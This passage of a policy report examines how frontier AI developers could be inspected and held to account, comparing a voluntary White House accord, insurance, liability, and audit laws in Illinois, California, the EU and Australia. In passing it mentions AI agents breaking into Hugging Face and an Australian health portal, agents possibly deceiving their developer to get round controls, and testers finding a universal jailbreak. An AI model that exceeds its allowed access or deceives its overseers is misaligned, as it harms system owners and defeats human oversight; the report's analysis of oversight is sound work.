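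| Statute | A regulator or attorney general | Audits and disclosure, on pain of a fine |
| Power to stop a model | A regulator | Repairs before the model goes on sale or back on sale |

The order isn't fixed. A customer worth a billion dollars a year can frighten a company more than a small fine does.

### Reputation and a signed promise

A finding that an AI model is dangerous can help its developer's reputation as well as hurt it, because customers also learn that the model is powerful. In spring 2026 Anthropic was keeping Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, from the public. Transformer reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called this kind of warning "incredible marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling bomb shelters. He was attacking a competitor, but he had a point. Findings about carelessness, such as alarms that nobody read, don't make a company's products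 look more powerful, so they probably put more pressure on it than findings about dangerous abilities.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence turned reputation into a written promise. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its clauses, which commit each company to four layers of control:

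1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and sees that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company fixes the faults.

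Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it isn't a new law and doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide what to show, and the auditor's report goes to the company's board.

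That last clause is still worth having. When INPO's president gave up on Peach Bottom's executives, he wrote to the company's directors, and the head of the company resigned within a month. An auditor under the Accord can likewise go to a committee of directors, who can't easily say that safety is somebody else's job.

The Accord might also have slightly more legal force than intended. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission has used that law against firms that broke public promises about privacy. It could try the same against a signatory that never hired an auditor, but it would have a much weaker case against one that hired a bad auditor, because the Accord sets no standard for the quality of the audit.

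### Customers who could refuse

Business customers can make an audit almost compulsory without any law. Companies that buy online software commonly ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's assessment of the seller's security controls, and a seller without one loses contracts. Banks, hospitals and government departments could ask AI developers for an inspector's report in the same way.

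But a customer can set terms only if it is willing to go without the product. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was limiting Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and had just admitted another 150 organisations. A bank that has waited months for access is poorly placed to make demands. Governments have the same difficulty. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, yet the National Security Agency was reportedly using a version of Mythos, according to Transformer.

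Customers also care mainly about what they buy. A hospital has good reason to ask whether a model leaks patients' records, but little reason to ask how the developer's engineers use a model that isn't for sale. Customer pressure would therefore help least with the internal use of unreleased models.

### Could an insurer do for AI what Hartford did for boilers?

Hartford could make owners repair their boilers because it could refuse to insure them, and it wanted the repairs done because it would have to pay if a boiler exploded. An AI insurer could work similarly. It would inspect a developer before offering cover, make repairs a condition of the policy, pay when something went wrong, and use the claims to decide what to inspect next.

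Some insurance of this kind already exists. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched in 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents, has auditors test agents against it, and arranges cover for companies that pass. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay out if an AI product performs worse than its maker promised. These products suit everyday failures, such as a chatbot that offers customers refunds they aren't due. Many insurers would rather not cover AI risks. Since January 2026, a standard set of American policy forms has let them exclude claims arising from generative AI.

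Frontier developers are harder to insure because their worst losses could arrive together. Hartford had 2,500 boilers on its books in 1869. If one in 500 exploded each year, independently of the others, it could expect:

2,500 × 1/500 = 5 explosions a year

In about 96 years out of 100, the number of explosions would be between one and nine, so Hartford could set a premium and keep enough money in reserve. If instead every boiler had the same hidden flaw, and all 2,500 would explode in the same year or not at all, the average would still be five a year. But the insurer would have no claims for centuries and then 2,500 at once. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a flaw in one is in all of them. An insurer that covered thousands of businesses using the same model would be much closer to the second case.

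Rare losses are also hard to price. Boiler insurers had hundreds of explosions a year to learn from, but nobody knows whether the chance that a given developer causes a catastrophe next year is one in 100 or one in 10,000. An insurer that overestimates the risk charges too much to find buyers, while one that underestimates it looks profitable for years even though its inspectors are missing the danger.

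And some losses are too big for any insurer. A policy has a limit, and the insurer's interest in preventing harm stops there:

value of an inspection to the insurer = fall in the yearly chance of disaster × policy limit

Suppose an insurance policy pays at most $300 million, a disaster would cost the world $10 billion, and a thorough inspection would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The inspection would save the insurer an average of $1.5 million a year and the world $50 million. The insurer would pay for a moderately deep audit, which Brundage and colleagues priced at $1 million or more. It wouldn't pay several million a year for the deepest kind, even though that audit would save the world many times its price.

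The nuclear industry had this problem too, and Congress dealt with it in 1957 by limiting how much a reactor's owner could owe for an accident. Under the present rules, the owner of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, every owner in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to want the others inspected. To match that sum, six AI developers would each have to promise about $2.7 billion, and a law would have to require them to do so. Developers may not want insurance on those terms, and a start-up might be unable to afford it.

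Insurance is therefore a promising way to pay for inspections for ordinary failures, such as leaks of customers' data and agents that damage a client's systems. For catastrophes, an insurer on its own would inspect too little.

### Lawsuits

Insurers sell liability cover because courts make careless companies pay damages. If an AI model injures somebody, an American court will usually ask whether the developer took reasonable care, and a favourable inspection report would help the developer argue that it did.

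An earlier version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies that could certify AI models and withdraw the certificates, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise.

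A legal presumption in favor of certified developers would have given them an excellent reason to seek inspection, but also to seek the most lenient certifier. Gujarat's factories found plenty of lenient auditors when all they wanted was a clean report, and a certificate that also helped developers win lawsuits would have been worth far more. The legislature dropped the presumption, and the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). That seems right, although it leaves developers with a much smaller reward for hiring an inspector.

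Liability also gives a company a reason to avoid inspection. If an inspector warns in writing that a monitor ignores one type of alarm, and the company does nothing, the warning could be the best evidence against the company after an accident. That risk gives a company with an inspector already on site a strong motive to fix what she finds, but it may lead other companies to prefer not to know. Liability therefore works better when something else requires the inspection.

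Courts have other limits. They act after the harm, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. The victim has to show what caused the injury, which may be difficult if the developer holds the evidence. European rules are becoming somewhat more favorable to victims. A revised product liability directive treats software as a product, and a person harmed by a defective product needn't prove that its maker was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

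### What the laws require

By late 2026 only one American state had passed a law that makes AI developers undergo outside audits. The main schemes compare as follows:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | EU AI Act, Article 92 | Australian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Nobody has to take part | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | "Frontier AI" companies that want to operate in Australia |
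| Who inspects | An auditor the developer hires | A state-recognised verifier, if the developer hires one | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Independent evaluators, with a new regulator to enforce |
| What the developer must open | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | Whatever it agrees to | The model and source code; draft rules add weights and employee-level access | Undecided |
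| Who gets the report | The public and the state, with redactions | The client; the verifier reports to the state on its own methods | The Commission | Undecided; incident reports go to the government |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None for refusing an audit | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | "Significant", amount undecided |
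| Start | Audits from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027; criteria for verifiers due a year later | Fines since 2 August 2026 | Undecided |

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement for AI developers in the United States. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 7 July 2026, and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls it the first in the country to require such audits. Laws in California and New York require the same companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill.

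Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, an auditor checks every year whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. The company may make the auditor read documents on its premises and stop her from taking notes or making copies. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the company has to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. If those officials ask for the report itself, the company may still apply its redactions. An arbiter, or at least an official with a right to the full text, would have been useful.

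The law does cover models that a company doesn't release. The company's framework must address the risks of using them internally, and the company must normally send the state a summary of those risks every three months. The incident rules are narrower. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it under this law only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Even then, OpenAI could have argued that the agents were taking part in a test.

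The fines are low. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.015%, whereas the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. A first fine, which is at most $1 million, might even cost less than a moderately deep audit. According to FINRA's former head of enforcement, large American brokers reached the same conclusion about its fines.

California's two laws regulate the inspectors rather than the developers. SB 813 requires a state agency to recognise "independent verification organisations" that have the right skills and are independent of the companies they assess. Companies may pay them at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Under the law's explicit terms, no developer has to hire one, so the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* fairly calls it a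 "voluntary flexible framework". The legislature also removed a provision in earlier versions that created a state commission on AI standards.

Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 on the same day. It creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. Under a 2025 version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, auditors would have paid a fee to enrol, and anyone could have reported an auditor's misconduct to the state. The register is useful preparation because, if California later makes audits compulsory, the state will already know who is fit to carry them out.

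The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. OpenAI was backing the bill by mid-September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). It was still only a proposal then, and unless Congress passes it, each company can decide whether to admit evaluators.

In **Australia**, an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics, and the government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. On 10 November, the government released 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and announced a plan for mandatory standards. Piper Alderman explains that the plan would require companies to admit evaluators, report incidents, keep up with new standards, maintain security controls at every stage, manage serious risks and publish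 safety frameworks.

A parliamentary committee had also suggested limiting how the government could use what companies voluntarily disclose about incidents, so that a company's prompt report wouldn't be used to prosecute it. This wasn't in the announcement, but the government has agreed to explore something similar. That would make AI incident reporting more like the aviation scheme in which pilots report their own mistakes.

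### From a finding to a repair

In spring 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model that could carry out long simulated cyberattacks. Its experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way of asking that gets past the safeguards generally. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute couldn't check the final version. OpenAI released the model, as no law required it to satisfy the testers first. The safeguards may well have been sound, but OpenAI stood to profit from the release it was deciding on.

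Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She listed several, among them a duty to fix deficiencies. Most of the schemes lack that duty or can't enforce it:

- **The Accord** promises twice that the company will fix faults, but nobody can enforce the promise.
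- **Illinois** lets the auditor recommend improvements and doesn't require the company to adopt them. It can, however, fine a company that breaks its own safety framework.
- **California's SB 813** requires neither the inspection nor the repair.
- **The EU** can order a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Australia** proposes a duty to manage serious risks, which could include repairs if the law defines it well.

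The Illinois fine has a loophole. Suppose an auditor finds that a company promised to test every model before staff used it, but let engineers start early. The company can comply by testing sooner or by rewriting its framework to promise less. Promising less is legal as long as the company publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, though doing so is embarrassing. A fixed minimum for all frameworks would close the loophole, and a standards body should write it.

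A law could also require developers to respond to each finding without giving inspectors the power to order changes. When the US National Transportation Safety Board recommends a change to the Department of Transportation after a crash, the department has 90 days to say in writing whether it will adopt it, and must give reasons if it won't. An AI developer could likewise be required either to accept each finding and set a date for fixing the problem, or to reject it and explain why to the regulator. A second visit would show whether the fix worked. This would help inspectors and engineers keep cooperating, since a developer that disagreed could propose a better remedy.

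The power to stop a model makes a regulator hard to ignore. In March 2026 the European Commission published draft rules for its evaluations. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, responded with *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk explains that the Commission could take interim measures against a serious risk, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opened formal proceedings. Uuk wanted the rules to say plainly that this also applied to models already on sale, and to let the Commission act while proceedings were under way. Both requests are reasonable because investigations may take many months.

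But the EU's law mostly covers models on the market. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, so a developer could probably keep using a dangerous model internally without facing a recall. To stop that, a regulator would need the power to suspend a training run or an internal deployment. Officials would have to be very sure before using it, because a wrong decision could set a company back by months. A power to suspend one use of a model, such as giving it access to the company's own code, would be easier to use and therefore more credible.

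### Private inspectors or the state?

The main argument for private inspectors backed by a regulator is that private bodies can more easily hire people with the necessary skills. The few people who can assess a frontier model work for developers or for organisations such as METR and Apollo. Government salaries can't easily attract them, and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has struggled even to keep a director. Private bodies can also start now, while a new agency would take years to set up. Nuclear power suggests that the combination can work, since the industry body INPO does the more intrusive inspection and the government can close a plant.

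The first objection is that private inspectors would be making the law. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, complained that Illinois was asking private parties to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's sponsor in the state house, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. He may be too confident, because Latham & Watkins expects the pool of auditors to be small at first, since accountants may not know enough about AI safety and AI researchers may not have experience with formal audits. Still, auditors can judge fairly objectively whether a company kept its own promises. TechNet's complaint would be stronger if Illinois had asked them to decide whether a model was safe.

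The more serious objection is that Illinois still lets developers choose and pay their auditors, though it bans any financial interest between them and any fee that depends on the result. Gujarat's old system also let those being audited choose and pay their auditors, and it produced many false passes. A regulator that backed private inspectors would need to assign them, or at least recheck a random sample of their work.

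The best argument for direct state inspection is that a government inspector doesn't need a developer's goodwill. METR softened its wording because it feared losing access, whereas the Commission can demand access. Its draft rules covered a model's weights, the computers it runs on, and every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission could also make a company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were testing, which answers Brundage and colleagues' worry that developers would train models to pass the tests. No private assessor has obtained terms like these for a whole company. A state can also compare every developer and punish officials who leak secrets.

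But states make mistakes. Government inspectors gave the Davis-Besse nuclear plant their best rating while acid was corroding its reactor. A government may also want its national companies to win a race, and its support for inspection can change with an election. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asked for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Review under the order is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all praised the order, which suggests that it didn't ask much of them.

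State inspection can also be more secret than private inspection. Uuk found nothing in the European draft about publishing evaluation results, and asked for redacted summaries. With METR's redacted report on Anthropic, the public could at least read what METR had concluded.

Under the European rules, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, which shows that a state can use private expertise and keep the authority for itself. The experts' independence is a weak point. The draft told the Commission to consider an expert's contracts over the previous 12 months, whereas the EU's medicines agency looks back three years at employment in the drug industry. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, Uuk proposed letting people come straight from developers until August 2028 and applying stricter rules after that. He also wanted experts to wait a year after an evaluation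 before working for any developer. The waiting period seems more important than the ban on past ties, because having worked at OpenAI helps an evaluator know where to look for problems, while hoping to work there next year may make them reluctant to look.

On balance, the state should hold the right of entry and the power to punish, and for now private bodies should supply most of the inspectors. A small public team would have to check their work, or the state would have no way to know whether the inspections were any good.

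### Do voluntary schemes delay law?

Companies have a reason to volunteer for mild oversight when harsher oversight is likely. Legislators who see six companies sign an accord may decide that the problem is under control. The chemical and offshore oil industries both set up their own programmes after disasters, and outsiders were still asking for stronger ones years later. In AI, the White House told three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action. The Accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

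There is also evidence that voluntary practices can lead to legal requirements. Developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before California, New York and Illinois required them, and legislators in those states borrowed the idea. OpenAI and Anthropic supported compulsory audits in Illinois after years of inviting outside testers. A company that already pays for inspection has a reason to want its rivals to pay as well. Legislators can also learn from voluntary schemes what works. If they had written a law on embedded evaluators in 2024, they would have had no example to learn from.

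The two views are compatible, because a voluntary scheme can make a law easier to write and also give people an excuse to delay it. Which happens probably depends on whether the scheme has a deadline. Hartford published its boiler standards in 1888, and Massachusetts made such rules binding only 20 years later, after the Brockton explosion. If Congress set a date on which the Accord's promises would become law unless Congress chose otherwise, companies could use the time to work out the details but couldn't gain by delaying.

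Illinois has a partial safeguard. A developer can meet the state's requirements by complying with an equivalent federal law or guidance document, but only if the law or document includes independent audits and the reporting of serious incidents. A voluntary accord with no rules on incidents shouldn't qualify.

### Developers abroad and published weights

People object to any law that binds American developers on the grounds that foreign ones will ignore it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its V4 model in spring 2026 and said it was three to six months behind the leaders. If inspection delayed American companies by six months, they could lose that lead. But an audit that runs alongside the work need not delay it, and the annual audit in Illinois doesn't have to finish before a release. Requiring a model to pass inspection before release is more likely to cause delays.

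Governments can regulate foreign companies that do business in their markets. Australia's duties would apply to any frontier company that wants to operate there, and the EU's apply to models on its market wherever the developer is based. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would be a step towards mutual recognition. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could meet one of the bill's duties by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements. That could spare companies from having to satisfy several governments separately, much as boiler makers wanted one code in place of 22 stamps.

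The thresholds leave gaps. The operations needed to train a model are roughly:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each word × words of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (its internal numbers) on 30 trillion word fragments takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses a serious risk, but well below the 10²⁶ in the American state laws. An efficient developer could therefore come close to the frontier without having to be audited under Illinois law. A start-up that gives its weights away and earns less than $500 million could do the same.

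A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, because removing the official copy would leave thousands of others. Inspectors would have to examine such a model before release, and because somebody will strip out its safeguards, they would also have to test how it behaves without them. Illinois counts making a model available for copying as deploying it, so a developer above the threshold has to publish its safety information by the time it releases the weights.

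Outsiders can test published weights without the developer's permission. CAISI evaluated several of DeepSeek's models in 2025 without inspecting the company. Such tests can reveal a good deal about what a released model does, but not whether the company guards its unreleased models or reads its alarms. If testers find something bad, the websites that host the weights can remove them, and cloud companies can refuse to run them. Those firms have offices outside China, so courts there can reach them more easily than they can reach a developer in China.

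Elon Musk has suggested that the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Rivals would have more reason to find faults than a consultant who wants repeat business, but they would also be motivated to exaggerate those faults and copy what they saw. Chinese companies have little reason to accept American inspectors, and American companies already accuse Chinese ones of copying. The two sides might more easily agree to use the same tests and exchange the results, with each country inspecting its own developers.
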